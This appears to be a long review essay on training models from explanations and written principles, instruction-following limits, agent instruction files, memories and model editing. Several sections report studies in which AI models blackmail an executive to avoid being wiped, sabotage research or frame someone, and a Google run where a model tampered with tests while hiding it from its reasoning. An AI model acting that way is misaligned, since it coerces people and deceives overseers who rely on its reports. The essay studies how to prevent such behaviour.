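*PrimeX* (Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek, 2025) surveyed 858 people in the United States on topics such as food, medicine and economic inequality. Each person answered 30 questions and explained nine of the answers. A language model then predicted each person's other 21 answers from their background, those nine answers and the explanations.

The explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, from 45.2% to 48.1%. When the explanations came from one topic and the questions from others, accuracy did not change significantly (39.8% to 40.2%).

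They also scored individual explanations by how much each changed the log probability a model gave to the person's real answers. The average score was 0.024, a rise of about 2% in that probability if the logs are natural. The best explanation scored 0.317, a rise of about 37%, and the worst scored −0.503, a fall of about 40%. Most scores were close to the average, so most explanations had very little effect.

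These people's explanations are a fair test of how well a sincere reason generalizes, even though they were not correcting a classifier and had no reason to think about the other questions while they wrote. A reason for one opinion sometimes misled the model about the same person's other opinions, much as a suitcase handle was a good reason in one design and a bad one in another. The most useful explanations were more than twice as long as the least useful ones and closer in meaning to the questions whose answers the model had to predict. The least useful ones tended to reveal more about the person's worldview, which the model evidently couldn't use well.

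### What explanations cost

Yao and colleagues timed each step of their annotation. For hate speech, it took 12 seconds to label a post, 5 to look at the model's explanation and 25 to write a correction. But only 16% of the posts showed a pattern worth correcting, so annotators spent 80 minutes to get 34 explanations. That is about 2.4 minutes each, close to the three minutes pathologists needed for a ripple-down rule. Explanations for reviews took about half a minute each.

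The 80 minutes probably leave out some of the work. The three steps alone add up to 74 minutes, and two other annotators also had to check each explanation. If each check took as long as writing the explanation, the checks would have added 28 minutes, enough time to label about 140 more posts.

For images, Tao and Shokri use a commercial price list, on which a label costs 1.2 cents and a box around part of an image costs 3.6 cents. An image with both therefore costs 4.8 cents. Their results for the drawings of foxes and cats show when this is worth paying:

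| Images | Labels only: cost, accuracy | Labels and explanations: cost, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0.60, 59.4% | $2.40, 75.0% |
| 100 | $1.20, 62.1% | $4.80, 79.9% |
| 300 | $3.60, 70.7% | $14.40, 84.8% |
| 500 | $6.00, 75.4% | $24.00, 87.4% |
| 1,000 | $12.00, 83.7% | $48.00, 90.3% |
| 1,500 | $18.00, 88.1% | $72.00, 92.0% |

For $4.80, a developer could buy 100 explained images and reach 79.9%, or 400 plain labels and reach between 70.7% and 75.4%, so explanations are the better purchase at that budget. But 500 explained images cost $24 and give 87.4%, while 1,500 plain labels cost $18 and give 88.1%. Tao and Shokri conclude that paying for explanations is more cost-efficient than collecting more data, but on these figures that holds only for small budgets. The prices are also for work that any careful person can do, and a radiologist's outlines would cost far more. However, a hospital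 with only 50 cases of a rare disease doesn't have the option of labeling a thousand more.

### Do the gains last as data and models grow?

In the table, the benefit of explanations shrinks from about 16 points with 50 images to 4 with 1,500, much as KBANN's advantage shrank when examples were plentiful.

More examples don't make up for missing explanations if they all contain the same shortcut. Tao and Shokri repeated the experiment with a small square in one corner for foxes and in the other for cats, then tested the models on drawings without squares. Models trained on labels alone got 62.0% right with 50 images and 60.1% with 1,000. With explanations, they got 72.9% and 72.8%. Explanations removed only part of the shortcut's effect, since models trained on 1,000 explained drawings without squares reached 90.3%. Human explanations seem to help most where the data are misleading in a consistent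 way.

It is less clear how well explanations correct larger models, whose developers often provide reasons in other forms, such as written principles. Tao and Shokri used networks with only two or three layers for detecting features and left language models to future work. Hase and Bansal expected two opposing trends. Larger models would already know more of what explanations contain, but they would also be better at interpreting the rest. In 2022, *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* cited a 280-billion-weight language model that learned from explanations in its prompt, which smaller models had failed to do.

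In a small comparison from PrimeX, human explanations added 3.0 points to GPT-4o's accuracy and 1.8 to that of Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, so the larger model benefited at least as much. Explanations that a version of GPT-4o wrote in each person's place added 1.1 points for GPT-4o. Some of what people wrote was therefore predictable from their background and answers, but the generated explanations improved accuracy less than half as much as the human ones.

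Two papers suggest that supervising attributions can still change how newer image models behave. *GridVQA-X* (2026) adjusted a penalty of this kind to train some models to answer questions about images from the right evidence, and others to use planted shortcuts instead. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) steers vision transformers, a common type of large image model, away from shortcuts and reports that they cope better with unfamiliar images. It also argues that models trained on both images and text are quickly making hand-drawn masks unnecessary. If so, each image would require much less human work, but the masks would come from another model, which may have shortcuts of its own.

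## Does teaching a language model the reasons for a rule work better than teaching the rule?

A language model takes in text, so developers can write down how the model should behave and why, and use that document to produce training data. They don't have to turn the reasons into masks or logical rules first. It is hard to tell whether including the reasons adds anything, because the model may learn only the rule, or learn to recite the reasons without acting on them.

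### How written principles enter training

In 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a training method with two stages. In the first, a language model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against a principle drawn at random from a short list, and rewrote the answer. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model picked the answer from each pair that better fitted a principle. Those choices supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.

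The principles were mostly orders, such as to pick the less harmful answer, and gave no reasons. The model wrote reasons in its criticisms, and although these were often inaccurate or overstated, the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. With larger models, skipping the criticism worked about as well. So even in this early work, a written reason could accompany an improvement without doing much to cause it.

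Under Constitutional AI, the principles shaped the training data, but the finished model didn't need to know them. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains a model to recall a policy and reason from it before answering:

1. A model receives a request along with the relevant policy, and writes out its reasoning and then an answer.
2. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
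3. The developers remove the policy from the request and train the model on the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to supply the policy from memory.
4. In a final round of reinforcement learning, a grader with the policy rewards good answers. The grader doesn't see the reasoning.

In step 4, OpenAI hid the reasoning because rewarding it directly might encourage the model to write misleading reasoning. A later accident at Google shows why this is a sensible precaution.

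### Reasons in the published documents

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, explains the reasons for its guidance at length. For instance, Anthropic wants Claude to accept human oversight because imperfect training could give a model bad values without the model being aware of it, and people need to be able to notice and correct this. Anthropic keeps firm rules mainly for cases where a mistake would have very serious consequences or predictability matters most.

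The document also gives a reason not to rely on rules in other cases. Suppose developers train a model to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help the person. Anthropic worries that the model could generalise from this to caring more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. The rule would then do harm in conversations that have nothing to do with emotions.

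OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, reads more like a rulebook. It ranks instructions by who gave them and illustrates many of its rules with good and bad replies. Its reasons are mostly shorter and tied to single rules. For example, the model should not flatter users because flattery erodes trust.

Both documents contain far more reasons than the 2022 principles did. But they describe what the companies want, and only an experiment can show whether the reasons change what a model does.

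### Three kinds of training and one set of tests

The most direct evidence comes from Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested models on fictional dilemmas in which the model works as an agent, has a strong goal, and comes across an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model reads emails showing that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. In another it has a chance to sabotage research, and in the third it can frame someone for a crime. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or their base models. Anthropic published the dilemmas after both models' initial training, so neither model could have read about them.

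The researchers first tried training on cases like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these only lowered its average rate of misaligned actions across the three tests from 22% to 15%.

They then produced new transcripts by giving the model an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to work openly within society's rules, and removed the instruction before training. The model again turned down the unethical option in every transcript, but it now tended to explain its ethical reasons. In one transcript produced without the instruction, a model that assessed boat repairs spent most of its answer on safety and on how it compared with a rival system, and dismissed sabotage in a sentence or two. In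 a transcript produced with the instruction, a model facing a different dilemma worked through why altering performance data would be falsification, and decided to object to the unfair measure through proper channels. Training on the best set of these new transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%.

In the second kind of training, the user faces the dilemma instead of the model. In one example, a security engineer at a power company complains about a rule that a person must approve any automatic defence affecting more than 10% of the network. The company adopted the rule after an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers now exploit the delay. He asks what the new limit should be. Claude declines to pick a number and advises him to find out first why the earlier response went wrong. It also suggests letting easily reversible defences run automatically and keeping human approval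 for drastic ones. Clancey wanted stored reasons to support this kind of judgement.

| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens, or word fragments) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, ordinary refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, refusals with fuller reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
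| Advice to users with dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

With about one twenty-eighth as much text, the advice data did as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas. If conversations averaged 1,500 tokens, the advice data would contain about 2,000 of them.

The third kind of training used documents written by Claude. These were blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other texts that discussed its constitution, some of them critical, and fictional stories about AIs that behaved well. The researchers trained a base model on these documents and then on a small, general set of chats. The best combination cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories helped even though they were not about blackmail, and many described difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misaligned behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

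The results for the advice data and the documents aren't comparable, even though the advice data looks much more effective. The models started from very different rates because the advice data was tested on a finished product (22%) and the documents on a base model with little further training (65%). The 65% figure also covers only blackmail. The documents did require much more text, though. One set of more than 300 million tokens cut the rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling as the researchers added more.

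Improvements like these can disappear during later training, so Kutasov and colleagues also trained four versions of a smaller, Haiku-class model with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that had already trained on the constitution documents improved further and still did better than the others.

### What happened away from the test

A model that has learned only to refuse in one kind of dilemma would do well when tested on that kind of dilemma but would not improve elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this with an automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, even with 85 million tokens of well-reasoned refusals. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall result.

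This is the study's most important finding because both kinds of training seemed to solve the problem equally well on the original test. Anthropic also trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas of this kind before releasing it, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from the training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

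### Was it the reasons?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour, and that doing both seems to work best. Their results are consistent with this, but none of their comparisons changes only the reasons.

The fall from 15% to 3% comes closest to answering this question. The model refused in both sets of transcripts, so something other than the choice to refuse must explain the difference. But besides asking for reasons, the extra instruction told the model to acknowledge uncertainty, be open about what it was doing and leave final decisions to people. The better transcripts may have worked partly because, unlike ordinary refusals, they showed what else to do, such as raising an objection.

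The advice data have a similar problem. Claude drafted each reply and then rewrote it with the relevant section of the constitution in view. A model trained on the unrevised drafts misbehaved 19% of the time, almost as often as without this training, so nearly all the benefit came from the rewrite, which brought the replies closer to the constitution. But a rewrite can change both the advice and the argument for it, and the researchers don't separate the two effects.

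More varied training data also helped, even without added reasons. In another experiment, the researchers varied the background instructions in simple chats where someone makes a harmful request, and added descriptions of software tools that the model never needed. Results on the dilemmas then improved faster during training, by a small but significant amount. The advice conversations covered topics from copyright disputes to power grids, so some of their advantage over the artificial dilemmas may also come from variety.

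The audit result is hard to explain by refusals alone, so the study does not show that reasons add nothing.

 Still, the safest reading is that reasons helped as part of a package that also included better replies and more varied situations.

### Seven months later

Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, later wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The earlier study found the same pattern when it trained on cases like the test, but Lindsey's account suggests that the success of the advice data was not typical of Anthropic's attempts to change a model's character.

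Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a result that points the other way in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods to correct ten known faults, including deception and flattery, and improve them by repeatedly checking scores on public tests. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in audits made up of longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large, though one might expect methods developed this way to produce only narrow fixes. This may be because each method had to do well on several tests at once, which makes it harder to succeed by fitting the quirks of one. Anthropic notes that nobody checked whether these gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

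There is little independent replication of the work on reasons. A related study from the same month, *Model Spec Midtraining*, also comes from Anthropic and is listed on its *Alignment Science Blog*. According to a commenter on Hacker News, the study gave toy values to three openly available models with 8 to 32 billion weights and examined how training in one context affected answers to loosely related questions. Outsiders can download the resulting models, which makes the work easier to check.

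### When a penalty changed only the stated reason

All of these methods assume that training on a written reason affects whatever produces the model's behaviour. An accident at Google shows how this assumption can fail. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program.

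Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and produced no released model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that usually indicate hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

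If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A developer who only counted suspicious words would have thought the model was improving when it was cheating more.

A simplified example shows why training can have this effect. Suppose a model can solve a hard programming task honestly 40% of the time, or pass every time by tampering with the tests. Passing earns a reward of 1, and any mention of tampering in the written reasoning subtracts 0.8 from the reward.

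| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tampers and mentions it | 1 | 0.2 |
| Tampers and doesn't mention it | 1 | 1 |

The penalty was meant to discourage tampering, but it depends on what the model writes, so the model can avoid it by tampering without mentioning it. Silent tampering then gets the highest reward, whereas nothing in the rewards favours silence when there is no penalty. In a comparable run at Google, the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, and the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence.

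Training changed the clothing classifiers' attributions much more than their accuracy, which is a milder form of the same problem. In both cases, the developers corrected a description of the model's reasons and hoped the reasons themselves would change too.

Written reasoning may also become less informative without any penalty. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Cheng adds that Gemini models are unusually good at controlling what they write in their reasoning when a test requires it.

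The tests in Kutasov and colleagues' study recorded whether a model blackmailed someone, not how well it argued, and the rate of blackmail fell. This suggests that the models learned more than how to talk about ethics. The training also differed importantly from Google's penalty because it paired each reason with the behaviour that the reason supported, while the penalty gave the model no example of a better action.

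### Is the model's background knowledge a domain theory?

In explanation-based learning, the domain theory determined how broadly a program could generalize from a reason. For example, it let one program extend "telephone" to "communicate". A language model has no such separate store of rules, but its earlier training on text may serve a similar purpose. If so, the same correction should have different effects on models with different earlier training.

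Kutasov and colleagues provide some evidence that the effect of training depends on what a model has already learned. They suspect that Claude treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction about AI often does. When they gave the AI in one of the tests a name other than Claude, the rate of misaligned actions was significantly higher, which is consistent with the model falling back on what it had read about AIs in general. When they first trained the model on stories about well-behaved AIs, and then on the same general chats they had used before, it behaved better. The later training hadn't changed, so the difference must have come from what the model had already learned.

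On this view, the documents resemble new entries in a domain theory, because they add information about the model's intended character that it lacked. The advice conversations are more like explained examples, which show how general principles apply to a particular case. Dietterich's objection that explained examples add no knowledge is weaker here, because both kinds of text can add information.

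The parallel is weakest on checking the reasoning, which was the older method's greatest strength. People could check the stacking program's proof for a faulty step, but they can't list what a language model has absorbed about AIs, ethics or blackmail, or prove what it will conclude from a new reason. Developers have to train the model first, and they will discover a bad generalisation only if they test for it. Anthropic's worry that the rule on professional help could teach a model to protect itself is an example. The rule doesn't cover self-protection, so any such lesson would come from associations the model already had.

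A symbolic program applied a stored rule whenever its conditions held, but a language model can state a principle without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to blackmail less, so the training did more than teach recitation. But the models' answers differed depending on whether a question asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

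## What happens when corrections to a model pile up?

Developers train a model on written principles before they release it. After that, its users mostly correct it one mistake at a time, as XCON's maintainers did. Users can add to the text the model reads or, if they have access to its weights, change a few of them. Problems build up differently in the text than in the weights.

### A hundred instructions at once

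Suppose a model follows each of 100 instructions 99% of the time, and its failures are independent. It will follow all 100 in only 37% of its answers (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). That share would rise to 90% if it followed each instruction 99.9% of the time, and fall below 1% if it followed each one 95% of the time.

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report and each instruction tells it to include a particular word. The best of the 20 models tested followed 68% of the instructions when given 500. According to the literature review in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), some reasoning models were almost perfect up to a critical number of instructions and then got worse quickly, while other models declined gradually or dropped early. With 150 to 200 instructions, models broke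 later instructions noticeably more often than earlier ones.

These results were out of date within a year. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 rerun by Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI agents. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the list. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words when the list reached 5,000, though its score dipped once, at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000 words, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half of 2,000.

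A score of 99% on 5,000 words still leaves 50 words missing, though. A missing word does little damage in a business report, but a coding agent that follows 99 instructions and breaks the one about not deleting data can do a lot. Including a given word is also one of the easiest instructions to follow. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, given one instruction at a time, added a title 100% of the time but used a specific character a set number of times in 62% of cases.

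### Where the simple calculation goes wrong

The 37% figure assumes that a model follows an instruction as reliably in a long list as in a short one. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested this with lists of 10 to 160 rules for a short essay. Five rules appeared in every list, such as an exact closing sentence and a set number of paragraphs. The rest required or banned particular words. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule, and how often we would expect it to if it had followed each rule as reliably as it did in the list of ten.

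| Rules | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | 94% |
| 20 | 88% | 75% |
| 40 | 77% | 24% |
| 80 | 60% | 0% |

The actual decline is much steeper, even though the added rules were mostly the easier kind. All five models in the study were at or very near zero by 80 rules. The task may explain part of this, because a short essay has limited room for dozens of required words.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports the same kind of decline with harder rules about form, such as putting sentences in alphabetical order. Across 15 models, the average chance of following a given rule was 72% when it was the only one. Each extra rule cut that chance to about 92% of its previous level, so with eight rules it was 41%. Once there were seven rules, GPT-5.5, the best model, followed all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models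 fell below half at three rules or fewer.

The calculation is also too pessimistic in another way. If models follow each of eight rules 41% of the time and failures are independent, they should follow all eight in less than 0.1% of answers. Vasileva measured 5.7%. Failures on different rules were only weakly related, so most of the gap probably comes from averaging over strong and weak models and over easy and hard rules. For example, if half the models followed each rule 80% of the time and the other half 2%, the average would still be 41%. With independent failures, the stronger half would follow all eight rules in 17% of answers, which would bring the rate across all models to 8%.

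*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in conversations where people add requirements as they go. The share of tasks in which a model met every format requirement fell from 33.4% with one requirement to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. In conversations of four to ten turns, models kept to early requirements as often as to recent ones, so forgetting did not cause the drop. Letting Qwen3.5 27B reason before answering raised its overall score from 22.3% to 37.6%, but reasoning also made this model family's responses about eight times as long, which makes every request slower and more expensive. Soar's expensive chunks involved a similar trade-off.

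### Rules that cannot all hold

Most of these tests leave out conflicts between rules, a difficulty that XCON's maintainers knew well. Vasileva's program drew sets of rules at random and discarded any set that no text could satisfy, which was about 32% of the sets of four rules and about 98% of the sets of 12.

Conflicts between pairs of rules would produce almost exactly this increase. Four rules form 6 pairs, and 12 rules form 66. If any two rules have a 6.2% chance of being incompatible, then 68% of sets of four are free of conflict (0.938⁶), but only 1.5% of sets of 12 are (0.938⁶⁶). The rules in an instruction file probably conflict less often than these, which all restrict the form of one short text. But nobody filters a real file for contradictions, so performance on real files could be worse than the benchmarks suggest.

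Vasileva also gave models rules that clearly contradicted each other, such as to include the word "telephone" and avoid the letter E. The models usually included the word and never avoided the letter. In other conflicts, they obeyed a ban on digits and dropped a requirement that needed them. All 15 models had the same preferences, which makes those preferences more predictable than the general tie-breakers in XCON's language. But they have as little to do with what the rule writer wanted as the tie-breakers did.

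Limiting where a rule applies seems to help. In *LIFT* (2026), each rule covers only one section of a document. With the number of rules per section held fixed, the best models did only slightly worse as rules were added for other sections, while smaller models continued to decline. XCON's subtasks and the structure of ripple-down rules had a similar effect.

### Do instruction files help coding agents?

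A model can follow a file of instructions without doing its tasks any better. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this with four coding agents on 300 established tasks from popular projects and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent worked without a file, with a file generated by a language model, and, on the new tasks, with the developers' file.

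Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the established tasks and 2% on the new ones. Developers' files raised it by 2.4%. All three differences could easily be due to chance, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Both kinds of file increased the cost of a task by more than 20% on average. With GPT-5.2, for instance, a new task cost $0.38 on average without a file and $0.54 with the developers' file.

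The extra cost arose largely because the agents followed the instructions well, and so explored more of the code, ran more tests and reasoned for longer. A useless line in an instruction file can waste much more time than a useless rule did in PRODIGY, because the agent may carry out the instruction, whereas PRODIGY only lost the time it took to test the rule's conditions.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared agents given no context file, the whole file at all times, or a set of topic pages they could consult. Claude Code completed 53% of its runs without a file and 56% with either the whole file or the pages. OpenAI's Codex completed 59% without a file, 57% with the whole file and 53% with the pages. The study used only 17 tasks, and Khatri estimates that it would have missed even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time. It is weak evidence on its own, but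 its results point in the same direction as those of the larger study.

The most interesting result in Khatri's study comes from one project whose file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per task without the warning. With the file, it ran the set 2.4 times and finished about a quarter sooner. Khatri had not planned this comparison, and it is based on five tasks. But the warning is one of the few lines in these studies that we can recognise as a reason, because it states a fact about the project that the agent can use to work out which tests to run.

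Both studies scored agents by whether their code passed functional tests. Those tests can't detect whether an agent followed an instruction like "single quotes, no semicolons", which a developer writes to keep code consistent. The studies are good evidence against using these files to make agents more capable, but much weaker evidence about whether the files help enforce a project's conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what an agent needs and can't find in the project's ordinary documentation. Neither study compared instructions that included a reason with instructions that didn't.

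### Skills and the problem of comparison

Many developers now move longer guidance into skills, which are written procedures, sometimes with code, that an agent loads when a task calls for them. SkillsBench, a 2026 benchmark, compares agents with and without skills that people have selected and checked. These skills raised the success rate by about 16 percentage points on average, but the gain was under 5 points in software engineering and over 50 in healthcare. Agents did worse on some tasks with skills. Skills that the models wrote for themselves gave no benefit on average, much like the generated instruction files. The small gain in software engineering also fits the results for those files, since models already know a lot about programming.

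*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) reviews how researchers assess such gains and finds that similar-sounding results often measure different things. A common mistake is to compare tasks where the agent loaded a skill with tasks where it didn't, since one set may be easier. Suppose an agent loads skills on 50 easy tasks and solves 40, then skips them on 50 hard tasks and solves 20. Its success rate is twice as high with skills, but if it solves 42 of the same easy tasks with skills switched off, the skills slightly hurt its performance. Zhang cites a study in which skills looked helpful in the first kind of comparison but harmful when the same tasks were run with and without them.

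Zhang also describes a web-browsing agent whose gains from extra guidance could disappear when the researchers gave the unguided agent more steps within a comparable budget. In another study, the names and descriptions of skills changed an agent's behaviour even when it never loaded them, so unused skills in a library can still have side effects.

### Agent memories that merge and discard

Some agents also write their own corrections, as notes on what worked and what failed. These notes would soon grow longer than a model can usefully read, so developers have built ways to manage their growth. Most of these methods have counterparts in research on learned rules from the 1980s and 1990s.

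One way to keep corrections from piling up is to merge duplicates. The video-analysis agent in Choi, Park and colleagues' *VMSA* (2026) learns skills from its successful attempts. After every 100 attempts, a language model merges the skills that describe the same procedure. The agent then retrieves only the skills most relevant to each question. McDermott's group had to remove duplicates by hand when it rewrote XCON's rules.

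Another approach is to test each correction before accepting it. *OptiSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a library of skills for turning written business problems into equations. When a skill misleads the model, the system drafts a repair and accepts it only if it fixes enough of the earlier failures without undoing too many earlier successes. MYCIN's builders reran old cases for the same purpose. OptiSkill also scores each skill based on its successful uses minus a penalty for misleading ones, and removes skills that stay in the lowest category. Before any of these repairs or removals, the library raised DeepSeek-V4's average accuracy from 70.9% to 73.9%.

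The closest parallel to discarding rules by utility is BEAM, a system that Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Memory as Belief*. It estimates what each memory contributes by repeating the task without it:

contribution = result with all retrieved memories − result without this one

A result is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a memory scores 1 if it turns a failure into a success, −1 if it turns a success into a failure, and 0 if it makes no difference. BEAM also tracks how much evidence it has, so one success in one attempt counts for less than 97 successes in 100. It predicts a memory's value for each task because advice that works on small problems can fail on large ones.

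BEAM's utility measure is better suited to corrections than Minton's because it counts whether the answer was right rather than time. But if two memories contain the same information, removing either one changes nothing, so both score 0 even if the agent needs one of them. Zito-Wolf had already seen the same problem in PRODIGY's estimates. BEAM partly compensates by also giving credit for the success of the whole set.

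Other systems keep their memories but limit when the agent consults them. *Ask Only When Needed* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent by running it twice from the same point, once with a memory lookup and once without, and rewarding the lookup only if it led to a better or quicker result. On a set of simulated science tasks, the agent succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for the best alternative, and needed about a third fewer steps. Mooney had limited the use of learned rules for the same reason.

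These methods all need a quick and reliable way to tell whether the agent succeeded. A solver can check an equation, but a company's instruction file often contains lines whose value shows up only months later, if at all. A rule that prevents one serious mistake a year would score 0 in nearly every comparison and might be among the first removed.

### Changing the weights

Model editing corrects a trained model by changing a small part of it. ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the best-known early method, and many later ones follow its three steps.

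1. **Locate.** The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Researchers scramble its internal representation of "Space Needle" until it loses the answer, then restore the original values in one place at a time. The places where this brings the answer back are likely to be involved in recalling the fact.
2. **Compute an update.** In the chosen layer, a table of weights W turns a pattern k, which stands for the subject, into a pattern v, which carries information about it. The method finds a new pattern v* that makes the model give the answer the editor wants.
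3. **Apply it.** The method replaces W with W + (v* − Wk)uᵀ, where it chooses u so that uᵀk = 1.

For the edited subject, the layer now produces Wk + (v* − Wk) = v*, as intended. For any other subject, with pattern k₂, the output moves by (v* − Wk) × uᵀk₂. ROME sets u so that uᵀk₂ is small on average, but it is rarely zero. If it is 0.02, the other subject's output moves by 2% of the change meant for the edited subject.

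One leak of this size is harmless, but a thousand in random directions would add up to about 0.02 × √1000 = 0.63, more than half of a full edit. This is only a rough picture of one layer, but it shows why side effects can grow even if each edit is made carefully. An edit to shared weights can slightly affect any input, whereas an XCON rule had no effect on orders that didn't meet its conditions.

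The first step also matters less than it seems. In 2023, Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and two colleagues found that where tracing located a fact did not predict which layer was best to edit.

### One edit, then thousands

For several years, researchers reported success rates close to 100% for single edits. In 2025, Wanli Yang and colleagues showed in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that much of this came from how the tests were run. Researchers usually fed the model the correct answer word by word and checked only whether it could predict the next word. When the model had to write the answer itself, average success fell from 96.8% to 38.5%. Yang and colleagues then made edits one after another, as a company correcting its model would, and the methods failed badly after only 1,000 edits.

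Newer methods are designed to stop the leaks. AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025) samples many patterns for knowledge that should stay the same and removes any part of the update that would affect them. In the notation above, uᵀk₂ becomes approximately zero for every sampled pattern. The edited models kept most of their general ability through a few thousand edits. UltraEdit (2025) reached a million edits in its developers' tests. We can't tell from these results whether the problem is solved, because the developers used different models and tests, and the *Mirage* study shows how much the choice of test matters.

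Earlier work, in 2024, found that a single badly chosen ROME edit could destroy a model's ability to write coherent text. Akshat Gupta and colleagues found that as edits accumulated, models first forgot other facts gradually and then broke down abruptly. The gradual forgetting was a separate problem from the sudden collapses, which they later traced to an irregularity in ROME's implementation. A corrected version avoided the collapses. Similarly, much of Soar's slowdown with large rule sets came from its matching algorithm.

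An edit can also do too little, by failing to update related facts. A model edited to say that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also identify Jack as the brother of Johnny's daughter. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested about 5,000 edits and found that editing methods often did not produce such consequences. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. A program with a domain theory would have derived the sibling relationship from a general rule about families, but an edit changes one association and leaves the rest of the model's knowledge unchanged.

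### Who keeps the corrections up to date?

Instruction files have the best records because developers store them alongside their code. *Agent READMEs* found that people maintain these files mainly by making small, frequent additions, and Chakrabarti's work shows that old lines tend to stay.

There is little evidence on who does this work. Chakrabarti compared how readily people delete their own instructions and other people's, but there is no record comparable to that of Digital's maintenance group. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends maintaining instruction files as carefully as software configuration, and gives an example of what happens otherwise. The header of an automatic code reviewer misstated how many rules the reviewer had. The error is small, but it means that someone had changed one part and not the other.

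About half of XCON's rules changed each year. The figures for instruction files aren't equivalent, because they measure how many files changed or how the deletion rate varies with age, not what share of all instructions people revised in a year. They also don't separate repairs from changes that the project's own development required. The studies of skill libraries and agent memories described here cover a series of test problems, not years of use. No comparable maintenance record exists for edited weights either. An experiment that makes a million edits in one session shows how many edits a model can hold, but not how many would still be right a year later.

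### When the model underneath changes

XCON's maintainers decided when to rewrite their system, but people who use a commercial language model often have to switch when its developer retires it. Arize could repeat the original IFScale test on three of the models first tested only because they were still available in May 2026. All three were due to retire in June, about 13 months after one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, came out.

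Edits to one model's weights don't carry over to another model because they were computed for the original weights, so someone would have to make and check every edit again. Further training of the same model can also undo edits. In 2025 Yinjie Cheng and colleagues edited models, trained them on other tasks and found that some of the edits had faded. People who run a downloadable model themselves can avoid both problems by neither replacing nor retraining it, but then they give up the improvements in newer models.

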